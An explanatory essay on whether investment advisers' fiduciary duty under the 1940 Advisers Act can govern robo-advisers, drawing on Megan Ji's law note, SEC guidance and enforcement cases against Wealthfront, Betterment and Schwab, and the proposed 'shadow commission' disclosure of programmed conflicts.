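# Investment-adviser fiduciary duty as a model for regulating robo-advisers

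## What the law asks of investment advisers, and how a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses algorithms to recommend or manage a client's investments. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the companies behind these services under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the main federal statute on investment advice. Courts and the SEC treat advisers under the Act as fiduciaries, which means they are legally bound to act in their clients' best interest. In *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017), a student note in the Columbia Law Review, Megan Ji asked whether a robo-adviser can meet duties that developed around human advisers. She argued that it can take enough care of its clients, and that regulators should worry instead about the conflicts of interest that a firm can program into the software.

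### From a fraud statute to a fiduciary duty

The 1940 text does not set out those duties. In 1935 Congress ordered the SEC to study investment trusts and investment companies, and in doing so the SEC found signs of abuse among advisers. Advisers lobbied hard against regulation of what they called a new profession. Congress was tired from weeks of negotiating a companion bill on investment companies and, according to Ji, settled for a thin statute on registration, disclosure and fraud. The fraud provision, Section 206, forbids an adviser to use any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" a client. A second clause forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" upon a client, and most of the later law comes from how judges read those words.

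The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, it bought shares in a company shortly before recommending them in the report as a long-term investment. Each time, the price and trading volume rose within a few days of the mailing, and the firm then sold its shares at a profit, a practice known as scalping. Subscribers did not know about these trades, and the SEC asked a federal court for an injunction that would make the firm disclose them in future reports.

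The trial judge ruled against the SEC, holding that "fraud" in the Act had its technical meaning and that the SEC had shown neither an intent to injure clients nor any loss of money. The appeals court agreed by five votes to four. This view was defensible, because the SEC had not proved that the reports contained any false figures or that the advice was bad.

Justice Arthur Goldberg, writing for the Supreme Court, reversed the decision. He cited the SEC's 1930s study, in which advisers themselves had warned that a financial stake could bias their advice without their noticing. Goldberg concluded that Congress wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose" all conflicts that might have this effect, conscious or not, and that requiring proof of bad intent would defeat the purpose. He also relied on the common law. Courts had long held fiduciaries to a stricter standard than strangers who bargain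 at arm's length, and a fiduciary who keeps quiet about a material fact may commit fraud by silence alone. Goldberg reasoned that Congress must have known this when it wrote Section 206, so the word "fraud" covered the failure to disclose the trades, whether or not any subscriber had lost money.

The firm also argued in its defence that it honestly believed in the shares it recommended. Goldberg thought this irrelevant, because the Act was "directed not only at dishonor, but also at conduct that tempts dishonor." Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, largely for the appeals court's reasons.

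Pritchard and Thompson (2018), in *Securities Law in the Sixties*, examined the justices' letters, memos and conference notes on the leading securities cases of 1962 to 1972. They found that the Court of those years used the purposes of the securities laws to guide its interpretation, rather than simply applying the text Congress had enacted. That is a fair description of *Capital Gains*, and it means that the adviser's duty rests more on an interpretation of the statute than on its words. Goldberg called the advisory relationship fiduciary but never announced a federal fiduciary duty. Arthur Laby, a legal scholar whom Ji cites, argues that later courts created the duty when they applied the decision. The duty's origin hardly matters in practice now, because the Supreme Court described the Act in 1977 and again in 1979 as establishing federal fiduciary standards for advisers, and lower courts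 and the SEC have followed.

### Care, loyalty and what a client can sign away

For decades, the details of the duty were spread across court opinions, staff letters and settled enforcement cases. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) brought much of it together. Some commenters had asked for a rule with fixed text, but the SEC refused, saying that broad principles let advisers adapt the standard to very different services. It also said that its interpretation created no new legal obligations.

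The duty has two halves. The first, the duty of care, is the duty to give competent advice that suits the client's circumstances and aims, and the SEC names three main parts of it:

- **Advice in the client's best interest.** The adviser must make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's finances, experience, financial sophistication and goals, and will generally have to update that picture as things change. It must also look into the investments themselves. Cost is one factor among many: the adviser need not pick the cheapest product, and does not discharge the duty by picking the cheapest without further thought.
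- **Best execution.** An adviser that chooses the broker for a client's trades must seek the most favourable total cost or proceeds under the circumstances, counting the quality of the broker's service as well as the commission.
- **Monitoring.** The adviser must keep watch over the account as often as the client's interest requires, given what the two have agreed. An adviser who takes a yearly percentage of the assets owes a good deal of monitoring. One who sells a single financial plan for a single fee probably owes none afterwards.

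The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly, in enough detail that the client can understand it and give informed consent. Saying that the firm "may" have a conflict is inadequate if it already has one. The SEC does not require the adviser to check that a particular client has understood the disclosure. Consent can even be implicit, as when a client reads the disclosure and opens the account anyway, but not if the adviser knows or should know that the client did not understand the conflict. If a conflict is too complex to explain to a retail client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it enough that it can be fully and fairly explained. Informed consent stops the conflict from being a breach in itself, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest.

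The parties can change much of this by contract, provided that the client has full disclosure and consents. For example, they can limit the adviser to a bond portfolio or agree on quarterly monitoring. But they cannot abolish the relationship of trust while keeping the advice. The SEC gives three examples of terms that would be inconsistent with the Act, however sophisticated the client: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act.

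In a footnote, the SEC states that automated advisers, like all other advisers registered with it, are subject to all of the Act's requirements, including the fiduciary duty. Using software therefore does not lower the standard, and the registered firm owes the duty. Arguing that a program has no motives would not help the firm much, because the SEC need only show negligence under the second clause of Section 206, although it must prove intent, or something close to it, under the first. The footnote leaves open the harder question of what counts as a reasonable inquiry when a firm questions clients through a web form.

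### Why the law prefers disclosure to prohibition

Under securities law, a fiduciary can keep a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Goldberg noted that some advisers had told the SEC that advisers should not trade at all for their own accounts in securities their clients held. The Supreme Court did not ban such trading, because the SEC had asked only for disclosure. That request fit the other securities statutes of the 1930s, which Goldberg read as replacing "buyer beware" with full disclosure rather than official judgments about which deals are good.

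Ji also makes a practical argument that a client may benefit from a conflicted adviser if the commissions the adviser collects elsewhere lower the client's fee. But the client can accept that trade only if they know about the conflict, so the law is strict about disclosure. An adviser that fails to disclose a material conflict cannot excuse itself by showing that it acted in good faith, had internal safeguards, or never acted on the conflict. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on clients reading and understanding the disclosures.

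Clients receive disclosure mainly through the brochure in Form ADV, the document an adviser files to register with the SEC. Part 1 of the form is mostly boxes and blanks for the regulator's use, while Part 2A, the brochure, describes the firm's services, fees and conflicts in plain English. The firm must deliver the brochure before or when the client signs, keep it up to date, and send a summary of material changes each year. False statements or material omissions in it are illegal, but the SEC does not vouch for its contents. The cover of Wealthfront's *Form ADV Part 2A* (2016), the brochure of one of the first independent robo-advisers, states that no regulator has approved or verified the information, and that registration "does not imply a certain level of skill or training." Since the 2019 reforms, retail clients also get a short relationship summary, Form CRS, which covers some of the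 same conflicts.

### One client's account

Suppose a 35-year-old client wants to invest $10,000 for retirement. (This example uses real methods but invented sums.) She first fills in an online questionnaire about her age, income, savings, goals and attitude to risk. The questions vary by firm. The *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), an assessment of 16 American services by the investment research company Morningstar, found that some ask a handful of questions and others more than a dozen.

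The program turns a client's answers into a risk score. Wealthfront's early *Form ADV Part 2* brochure describes one method. The firm measured a client's objective ability to take risk separately from her subjective willingness, and it checked her answers for consistency. If she accepted a large gamble in one answer and refused a small one in the next, the firm gave her a lower risk score.

The score then determines which of a fixed set of portfolios the client gets. Most consist of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and usually follow a market index at low cost. Wealthfront says in its *Form CRS Conversation Starters* that it looks for funds with high liquidity, low expenses and low tracking error, meaning that they stay close to their index. Our client scores in the middle of the scale and gets $6,000 in stock funds and $4,000 in bond funds.

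Suppose stocks rise by a quarter and bond prices don't change. She now has $7,500 in stocks out of $11,500, or about 65%, so she carries more risk than her score allows. Many services rebalance once a major holding drifts from its target by a set amount, and Morningstar gives 5 percentage points as a typical threshold. Here the program sells $600 of stock funds to buy bond funds, which restores the 60/40 split. A human adviser could do the same calculation but can't watch every account all day, so usually rebalances on fixed dates.

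Tax-loss harvesting means selling investments that have lost value and using the losses to offset taxable gains. If one of her stock funds in a taxable account falls from $3,000 to $2,500, the program can sell it and record a $500 loss, which she can set against a $500 gain elsewhere. It immediately puts the proceeds into a similar fund so that she stays invested. Tax law disallows the loss if she buys a "substantially identical" security within thirty days before or after the sale, so the program picks a fund that moves in much the same way but may, for example, follow a different index. Part of the benefit is only a delay in tax, because the new fund has a lower purchase price on record and will show a bigger taxable gain if she sells it later.

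The program does all this without her and can check her portfolio continuously, but it can't take a divorce or a lost job into account unless she reports it. Fidelity Go and Betterment, another early independent firm, prompt clients to retake the questionnaire at least once a year. Betterment and Vanguard also offer portfolios that grow more conservative as the client nears her goal. With the typical service, though, the split between stocks and bonds set by the first questionnaire stays the same until the client changes it.

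### What it costs, and how many use it

Ji gave the usual robo-adviser fee as about 0.25% of the client's assets a year, against 1% to 3% for a human adviser. On $10,000, that is $25 against $100 to $300. Morningstar later also found a median robo-adviser fee of 0.25%, and put the traditional adviser's fee at 1%. By those figures, a human adviser costs about four times as much, which is the low end of Ji's range of four to twelve times.

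Fees vary widely around the median. The most expensive service in the survey charged 1.87%. Flat fees take a larger share of small accounts, and the cheapest plan at Acorns, $3 a month, comes to about 2.5% a year of the firm's estimated average account of $1,425. NerdWallet's *Best Robo-Advisors*, a consumer ranking for 2026, lists Fidelity Go as free for balances below $25,000 and Schwab Intelligent Portfolios as charging no management fee. A firm that charges nothing for advice has to earn money another way, perhaps on the client's cash or through its own funds, and Ji's concern about conflicts of interest starts with these other sources of income.

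Estimates of the market's size vary widely. Ji wrote of nearly $45 billion in assets, and quoted one aggressive forecast of $2.2 trillion by 2020. Morningstar reports estimates of $634 billion to $754 billion for 2024, which is about a third of what that forecast predicted for 2020 and around 2% of the $36.8 trillion American retail market. Condor Capital, a wealth manager that tracks the industry, put the total at more than $1 trillion in late 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Best Robo-Advisors* (2024). Market movements can't explain a gap that large, and no total is very reliable to the nearest hundred billion. Individual firms have kept growing. Wealthfront (2026) reported a record $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026, but this includes cash accounts, so it is not comparable with the $6.8 billion under management that Ji recorded in 2017.

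The mix of firms running these services has changed more than the fees they charge. Established firms copied the technology of the start-ups that were expected to displace them, and now dominate the field. They also reintroduced human advice, and by the start of 2025 only one service in Morningstar's survey still offered none.

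## Can an algorithm meet the duty of care?

Ji was answering critics who thought a robo-adviser could never take enough care of its clients, including Melanie Fein, a Washington lawyer whose two papers on the subject were widely cited. In *Robo-Advisors*, Fein (2015) concluded that these services do not give personal advice and fail to "meet a high standard of care for fiduciary investing." Retirement Income Journal's *Industry-sponsored legal study attacks 'robo-advisors'* (2015) pointed out that Federated Investors, a traditional asset manager, had commissioned the paper. The funding is a reason to read Fein carefully, but a state regulator soon cited her work and reached a similar view.

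That regulator, the Massachusetts Securities Division, held in a policy statement of April 1, 2016, that fully automated robo-advisers "may be inherently unable to carry out the fiduciary obligations" of a state-registered adviser (quoted in Ji). The statement had little practical reach. States register only the smaller firms, and Insurance Journal (2016) noted that the policy did not cover SEC-registered advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront. The Division also promised to judge applicants case by case. It has not withdrawn the statement, which still appears in its *Policy Statements*.

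### The critics' three objections

The critics objected first to the questionnaires. Fein complained that robo-advisers ignore a client's dependents, monthly expenses, tax situation, other wealth and planned spending, according to a summary by NAPA, a trade group for retirement-plan advisers. Massachusetts added that the firms do not verify clients' answers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees brokers, gave an example of the possible harm. If a program harvests tax losses in only one of a married couple's accounts, it may produce losses they cannot use.

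Fein also objected, in *Robo-Advisers Aren't All They're Cracked Up to Be*, that the firms do not keep checking whether a client's investments still suit her, and that they try to limit their fiduciary duty by contract. William Galvin, the Massachusetts official in charge of the Division, agreed about the contracts, telling ThinkAdvisor (2016) that fiduciary standards apply equally to robo-advisers, who "cannot disclaim those away."

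Even a long questionnaire would not have satisfied critics who thought the duty requires human judgment. The legal scholar Arthur Laby said that a client on the phone can mention "wrinkles" such as an expected inheritance, while a form has no place for them. Galvin doubted that answering questions was enough for many investors and wanted a human to respond to them.

The last objection was that software can't calm a frightened client. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, asked in 2015 whether investors realised that a robo-adviser would not be on the phone to counsel them in a crash. Critics got an example on June 24, 2016, the morning after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, when Betterment stopped all trading on its platform for about two and a half hours. The company said it wanted to protect clients from panicked decisions and high trading costs. But it explained the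 halt so poorly that many clients did not know their orders were waiting, and they were angry when they found out.

This example is weaker than it looks. Betterment's staff used their judgment to decide when markets were calm enough to resume trading, and the halt was meant to prevent the panic selling that critics feared. The company's mistake was failing to tell its clients, and a firm of human advisers could have made the same mistake.

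### Ji's reply

Ji answers that the critics assume a stricter duty than the law imposes. Fein, for example, took her standard of care from the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which applies mainly to private trusts. Trustees owe a stricter duty than investment advisers do, and Ji found no court decision or SEC release that extended the trust standard to advisers.

Ji's first step relies on the parties' freedom to narrow the service by contract. Human advisers already do this when they write a one-off plan or manage only part of a portfolio. Ji reasons that a robo-adviser can do the same, since no legal authority requires a comprehensive interview or human judgment. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, similarly said in 2016 that a conversation with a "real person" about goals and risk can be more or less thorough, and so can an online questionnaire. *The Evolution of Advice* (2016), a paper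 by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also argued that digital and traditional advisers can equally meet the duty.

Ji then supposes that the duty does demand more than a questionnaire can deliver. Even so, she argues, the firm and its client could agree to relax it. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, describes fiduciary duties as default rules that the parties can change under five conditions, and Ji thinks robo-advisers meet them all:

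1. The client must be capable of making her own contract. Robo-adviser clients choose freely among competing services.
2. The client must have full information about any conflicts of interest. Firms have to disclose these in Form ADV.
3. The fiduciary must give notice of the change. Ji says clients know that the advice rests only on their answers to an online form, often with no human judgment.
4. The change must be fair. Clients accept a limited service in return for lower fees and for advantages such as continuous rebalancing.
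5. The client must consent clearly and specifically. Ji finds this consent in the decision to sign up, because clients know what the service can and cannot do.

### Do clients know what they are giving up?

The third and fifth conditions depend on clients understanding the service. Yet in discussing conflicts of interest, Ji describes the same clients as less sophisticated than most and in need of extra-clear disclosure. She also finds that clients can't tell from existing brochures whether a conflict will affect their portfolios, which makes it hard to see how firms meet the second condition.

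Ji could reply that some limits are easier to understand than others. Anyone can see that she has filled in a form and spoken to nobody, but it takes some financial knowledge to see how a firm profits from her cash. This distinction is fair but limited. Suppose the client in the earlier example, who invested $10,000 in a 60/40 portfolio, also owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying off the card would almost certainly do more for her than the portfolio. She knows that no human interviewed her, but she may not realise that the program never asked about debt, and she can hardly have given specific consent to an omission she didn't notice.

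Ji also relies on the SEC's enforcement record. The agency has rarely punished unsuitable advice, and then only in severe cases, such as when advisers borrowed money to buy speculative stocks for cautious clients. Ji takes this leniency as a reason not to make the quality of robo-advice a priority. But advisers may owe their clients much more than the SEC enforces. Ji explains that the SEC mostly pursues egregious violations because of how it allocates its resources, and that this leaves little law on doubtful cases. She also cites a rule that the SEC proposed in 1994 and later abandoned, which would have required a reasonable inquiry into each client's circumstances. The SEC said at the time that the rule would only make an existing duty explicit.

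The record does support the claim that it would be odd to demand more of software than the SEC demands of people. But Ji's own case for policing conflicts gives a reason to watch software more closely. She points out that human advisers differ in how they respond to temptation, while a biased algorithm affects every client. The same is true of a careless algorithm. If one human adviser forgets to ask about debt, only that adviser's clients suffer, but if a platform's questionnaire omits the question, no client is asked.

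The SEC's 2019 interpretation, which came out after Ji's note, requires an adviser to have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The first step of her reply largely holds, because the parties can still agree on a narrow service, and a short questionnaire may be enough for it. Her second step holds up less well, because a firm that agrees to do a smaller job can't use a contract to excuse itself from knowing enough about the client to do that job properly.

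### What the SEC found when it looked

The SEC's staff had already issued guidance in February 2017 that assumed robo-advisers could comply with the Advisers Act and suggested how. The guidance is the first document in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection on digital advice. The staff had seen questionnaires that asked only about age, income and financial goals, and some that gave clients no room to explain an answer. It suggested that firms consider whether their questions gather enough information to support the advice, and that they flag contradictory answers. It also suggested that, when a client picks a portfolio other than the recommended one, the firm consider telling her why it thinks another would suit her better.

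Other suggestions dealt with the software and how firms describe it. Firms should consider testing their code before and after deploying it, and telling clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. They should also describe when staff might override the algorithm, for instance by halting trading in a stressed market, as Betterment had done eight months earlier. They should not imply that they offer a comprehensive financial plan if they ignore a client's taxes or debts.

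In November 2021, SEC examiners reported that nearly all the advisers they had examined in an initiative on electronic advice had received a deficiency letter, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021). Compliance programs and portfolio management were among the most common problems. Some questionnaires risked giving clients advice that did not fit them because they used "a very limited number of data points," a phrase InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021) quoted from the report. NAPA reported weak policies for judging whether advice served a client's best interest and said many firms made no periodic checks.

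These findings support part of what Fein and Massachusetts said about questionnaires and monitoring. They do not show that robo-advisers were worse than human advisers, who also get deficiency letters. A deficiency letter lists problems for a firm to correct and is not a ruling that the firm broke the law. Firms could also fix these problems by asking more questions and checking their programs' output, which counts against the word "inherently" in the Massachusetts statement.

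In December 2018, the SEC (2018) announced its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, including one against Wealthfront. The firm had told clients who used its tax-loss harvesting service that it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales, the repurchases that can disqualify a tax loss. It did not do so for more than three years, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts. The SEC also faulted Wealthfront's advertising and compliance program. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

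The harm was probably small. Wealthfront told Financial Advisor (*SEC Charges First Robo-Advisors With Fraud*) that wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses it harvested from 2014 to 2016. By its figures, they reduced the average client's yearly harvest from 5.8% to 5.67%. Both sides' numbers can be right, because the SEC's 31% includes accounts with only one small wash sale. The violation was a false statement about monitoring, and the SEC did not allege that Wealthfront put any client in an unsuitable portfolio.

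The second firm charged that day, Hedgeable, paid $80,000 for misleading claims about its performance. It had compared its results with those of two competitors but included less than 4% of its own client accounts, and those accounts had done better than average.

Betterment's case was larger and better illustrates how automated care goes wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three problems with the firm's tax-loss harvesting. In January 2016 Betterment began to scan each account every other trading day instead of daily, but it still promised daily scans in some of its marketing in 2019. It also failed to tell clients who combined its own portfolio with another manager's that the program would harvest fewer losses for them. The restriction was sensible because it kept trades in one portfolio from disqualifying tax losses in the other. The third problem was two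 coding errors that switched the service off for some clients who had turned it on. One lasted nearly three years, and Betterment found both only after outsiders asked questions.

| Problem at Betterment | Clients or accounts that lost out | Tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans every other day | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits on combined portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
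| Coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,600 |

The coding errors affected the fewest clients, but the loss per client was about twenty times that from the slower scans. They are also the clearest failure of care, because the program did not do what clients had chosen and nobody at the firm noticed. Until April 2021, Betterment lacked adequate procedures to ensure that the engineers who changed the algorithms talked to the compliance staff who reviewed its disclosures.

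Even so, the SEC built the case mainly on false and missing statements, along with poor compliance procedures and record-keeping. Without admitting or denying the findings, Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for affected clients. As with Wealthfront, the SEC did not claim that the firm had recommended the wrong portfolios. One likely reason is that a false promise is easier to prove than a poor recommendation, because the SEC only has to compare what the firm wrote with what its software did.

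An SEC finding against Betterment also bears on Ji's use of Frankel's conditions. In July 2018 Betterment added a clause to its contract denying liability for tax losses that it failed to harvest. It did not notify existing clients, whose contracts left them to check the website for changes. The SEC held that changing material terms in this way violated the firm's fiduciary duty. So a robo-adviser can't assume that publishing a limit is enough to give its clients notice of it.

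Neither case turned on the conflicts of interest that worried Ji most, although the SEC's 2022 case against Schwab did.

### When a language model gives the advice

A language model could remove some of the critics' objections. Laby's "wrinkles" are much less of a problem for software that can hold a conversation. If a client says she wants to retire at 60, the software can prompt her to say whether she has a pension, and it can follow up if she mentions a debt or an inheritance. It can also talk with her at any hour during a market crash.

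But language models make mistakes that are harder to predict. A questionnaire of ten questions with four options each has 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and a computer can check which portfolio the program assigns to each set. A firm can't list every conversation a client might have with a language model, and the model may answer the same question differently on different days or after an update. The 2017 guidance on testing code still makes sense here, but the firm can only test a sample of conversations and then monitor real ones.

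A firm could reduce the risk by using the model to interview the client and a fixed program to choose the portfolio. The firm would still need to check the interview, because if the model records the wrong date for when the client will need her money, the program will choose a portfolio for that date.

Language models also weaken Ji's argument from consent. In 2017 she could say that the lack of human judgment was obvious to anyone filling in a web form. But a client who has had a long, sympathetic conversation with a language model about their finances may well think the adviser understands their situation, even if the brochure mentions the software's limits.

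The SEC has so far encouraged advisers to use AI without settling how the law applies to it. Brian Daly, director of its Division of Investment Management, said in December 2025 that for firms wanting to innovate this was "the Commission that you have been waiting for." The law firm Proskauer advised firms in its account of the speech, *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (2025), to start working out how existing rules might apply to their AI tools.

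Daly returned to the subject on February 3, 2026, in a speech to the board of the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. He said fear of liability was still slowing AI adoption, but the difficulties "should not be insurmountable," according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He noted that the industry had dealt with similar worries about quantitative models through disclosure and accepted compliance practices. He also suggested that AI agents might one day explain fund documents to retail investors, according to Jarvis's *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats* (2026).

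Daly left the main legal questions open. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) lists several: whether an AI tool might count as marketing or investment advice, whether it might require registration, and who is responsible for the information it generates. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) reported that he asked the industry for its views.

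A firm already registered as an adviser can't blame a language model for advice it gave through one. It also has to supervise the model, and many firms seem unready for that. In August, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that firms were using AI more than ever but that few had clear policies on human oversight.

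## Conflicts of interest built into the algorithm: disclose them or remove them?

A firm can test and supervise its software carefully and still design it to favour the firm. Robo-advisers often presented themselves as impartial because a computer earns no commission, and in 2015 the US Labor Secretary, Thomas Perez, praised them as cheap services that acted in their clients' best interests. Ji thought this view overlooked conflicts between the firm and its clients. She used a distinction from FINRA, the brokers' private regulator. In an employee–client conflict, an individual adviser gains from bad advice, for example through a kickback for recommending a certain bank's products. In a firm–client conflict, the whole firm gains. Software removes the employee's temptation by removing their discretion, but the firm still decides what the software does.

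Ji argued that automation makes a firm's conflicts worse, because a biased program affects every client. This is true, though a traditional firm can also bias all its advice by giving its staff a model portfolio full of its own funds. Automation also makes bias easier for regulators to measure. They can't measure how much a bonus sways a particular adviser, but they can run a program with and without the firm's preference and compare the results, a comparison on which Ji's proposal depends.

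### Affiliated brokers and in-house products

Ji read robo-advisers' brochures and found two common conflicts. One is that some firms send all their clients' trades to a broker with the same parent company. Betterment did this, and warned in its 2017 brochure that clients might get less favourable trades as a result. Its clients paid one flat fee that covered trading, so they paid nothing extra for each trade. Ji's concern was the spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer buys a security and the higher price at which it sells. A wider spread earns the dealer more at the client's expense, and Betterment's clients could not choose another broker without leaving the service. Ji did not show that they got worse prices. The arrangement is also common among human advisers, almost 20% of whom had an affiliated broker in 2006.

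The other conflict arises when a large money manager's robo-adviser recommends the manager's own products. Vanguard charged 0.30% a year for its service and Merrill Edge 0.45%, and both earned further fees when they put clients into affiliated funds. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, so it depended entirely on this kind of income. When the service launched in 2015, it kept 7% to 30% of each client's portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, and clients could not opt out.

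### The shadow commission

The first part of Ji's proposed two-part rule would require a robo-adviser to state whether it had deliberately programmed a conflict into its algorithm. Many brochures left this unclear. For example, FutureAdvisor, which belonged to the asset manager BlackRock, disclosed only that investing in an affiliated product "may mean" that BlackRock received fees.

A firm that had deliberately programmed the conflict would also have to give each client a figure Ji called a shadow commission. This is the client's expected return without the conflict minus the expected return with it, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The firm would update the figure whenever it delivered its Form ADV brochure. For conflicts that might only influence programmers unconsciously, Ji would have kept the existing disclosure rules, because nobody can tell how large the effect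 is.

Here is an invented example. A client has $50,000, and the program keeps 15% of it in cash when 5% would suit her. The firm expects investments to return 6% a year and cash 1%. Her expected return is 5.25%, but with 5% in cash it would be 5.75%. The quicker way to get the difference is to multiply the extra cash by the return it misses:

0.10 × (6% − 1%) = 0.50%

The shadow commission is therefore 50 basis points, or $250 a year. That is twice the typical robo-adviser fee of 0.25%, so a "free" service with this conflict would cost her more than an ordinary one without it. She could not easily work this out from a brochure that said only that the firm earns interest on her cash.

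The firm can lower the calculated shadow commission through its choice of assumptions. If it expects investments to return only 4%, the shadow commission on the same portfolio is 30 basis points. If it also decides that holding 10% in cash would suit the client, the figure falls to 15 basis points.

| Expected return on investments | Cash said to suit the client | Shadow commission | Yearly cost on $50,000 |
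|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 50 basis points | $250 |
| 4% | 5% | 30 basis points | $150 |
| 6% | 10% | 25 basis points | $125 |
| 4% | 10% | 15 basis points | $75 |

A regulator could require every firm to use the same expected returns, but it would have more trouble prescribing how much cash suits each client, because reasonable advisers disagree about that. Cash is also safer than shares, so part of the return a client loses by holding it may reflect the portfolio's lower risk. A fair calculation of the loss would compare portfolios that carry the same risk.

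### What Schwab told its clients

Ji's main example was the cash that Schwab held in client portfolios, and the SEC later brought a case about it. Schwab was fairly open in its January 2015 brochure, which acknowledged a conflict of interest in setting the cash level and said that most of its strategies held more cash than similar managed accounts did. Raymond James estimated that clients could be giving up as much as 75 basis points. Adam Nash, chief executive of the competitor Wealthfront, argued that a young saver could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars over time. Schwab replied that the cash was not against its clients' interests.

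Soon afterwards Schwab changed its fee structure and its brochure. It promised to refund any compensation above 0.30% of a client's assets, but the passage Ji quotes from the 2017 brochure applies this limit to income from funds and does not mention the bank's income from cash. Schwab also began attributing the cash level to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" like that of its other managed products.

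Ji cited this phrase as an example of wording that indicates a conflict exists but is not deliberately programmed into the algorithm. She added that such wording left the conflict's effect unclear. Five years later, the SEC found the phrase misleading.

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), three Schwab companies made misleading statements about their robo-adviser from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab had told clients that the service used a "disciplined" methodology and would seek "optimal" returns. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash in clients' portfolios would make them less money with the same amount of risk. This undercuts the defence that clients were giving up some return for safety.

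Schwab made its money by moving the cash to its bank, lending it and keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees, but did not tell clients how the cash would reduce their returns. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make."

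The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients. JD Supra's *SEC Charges Schwab for Misleading* divides this into about $45.9 million in disgorgement (repayment of improper gains), $5.6 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. The SEC found that the two companies acting as advisers had violated the second clause of Section 206, which requires only negligence. Schwab also had to hire a consultant to review its disclosures and marketing. The terms the SEC announced did not limit how much of a client's money Schwab could keep in cash, so Schwab could continue to offer the service if it described it honestly.

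The case supports Ji's view of where the danger lay. It also shows why ordinary disclosure was inadequate. Schwab told clients in its 2017 brochure that its bank earned revenue from their cash, but it did not honestly explain how it chose the amount of cash or what that cost them, which is roughly what Ji wanted firms to do.

But her rule would have relied on Schwab to provide it. A firm that attributes its cash level to a disciplined methodology could also say that it had programmed no conflict, and it would then owe clients no shadow commission. The rule gives firms a reason to say so, since only deliberate conflicts trigger the extra disclosure. A firm could also have managers set a minimum cash level and let the algorithm choose the best portfolio within that limit. It might then claim that the algorithm itself was unbiased.

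A false answer would at least be easier to punish than a vague one. If Schwab had published a shadow commission of zero, the SEC could have compared it with the company's internal analyses. The threat of punishment would deter some firms, but it might not help clients quickly. The SEC announced its case against Schwab more than seven years after the misleading statements began. To protect clients sooner, Ji's rule would have to require someone outside the firm to check the calculation before clients relied on it.

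### Does disclosure help the client?

Ji considered banning deliberate bias altogether, which she conceded would be simpler for investors to understand and would protect them most fully. She rejected a ban because American securities law generally relies on disclosure rather than prohibition, and because money managers offer robo-advisers to sell their other products. If Schwab could not favour its own bank and funds, Ji reasoned, it would not offer its free service, and investors would have fewer choices.

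This argument has some merit. All else being equal, a client who pays a shadow commission of 15 basis points and no fee does better than one who pays 25 basis points for unbiased advice. Someone who wanted to hold a lot of cash anyway might lose nothing. But Ji probably overstates what a ban would destroy. Schwab could have charged an openly stated fee instead, as Vanguard did, and clients could have compared it much more easily with the fees of other services.

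The case for disclosure also assumes that people who learn of a conflict can protect themselves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of the coins in a series of jars, seen only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars more closely and send the guessers a suggestion. The researchers paid some advisers more when their guesser was accurate, and others more when the guess was high. They told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

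Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their guesses worse and earned their advisers more money. The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

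Later experiments were less discouraging. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013) that disclosure had little effect in either direction. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it.

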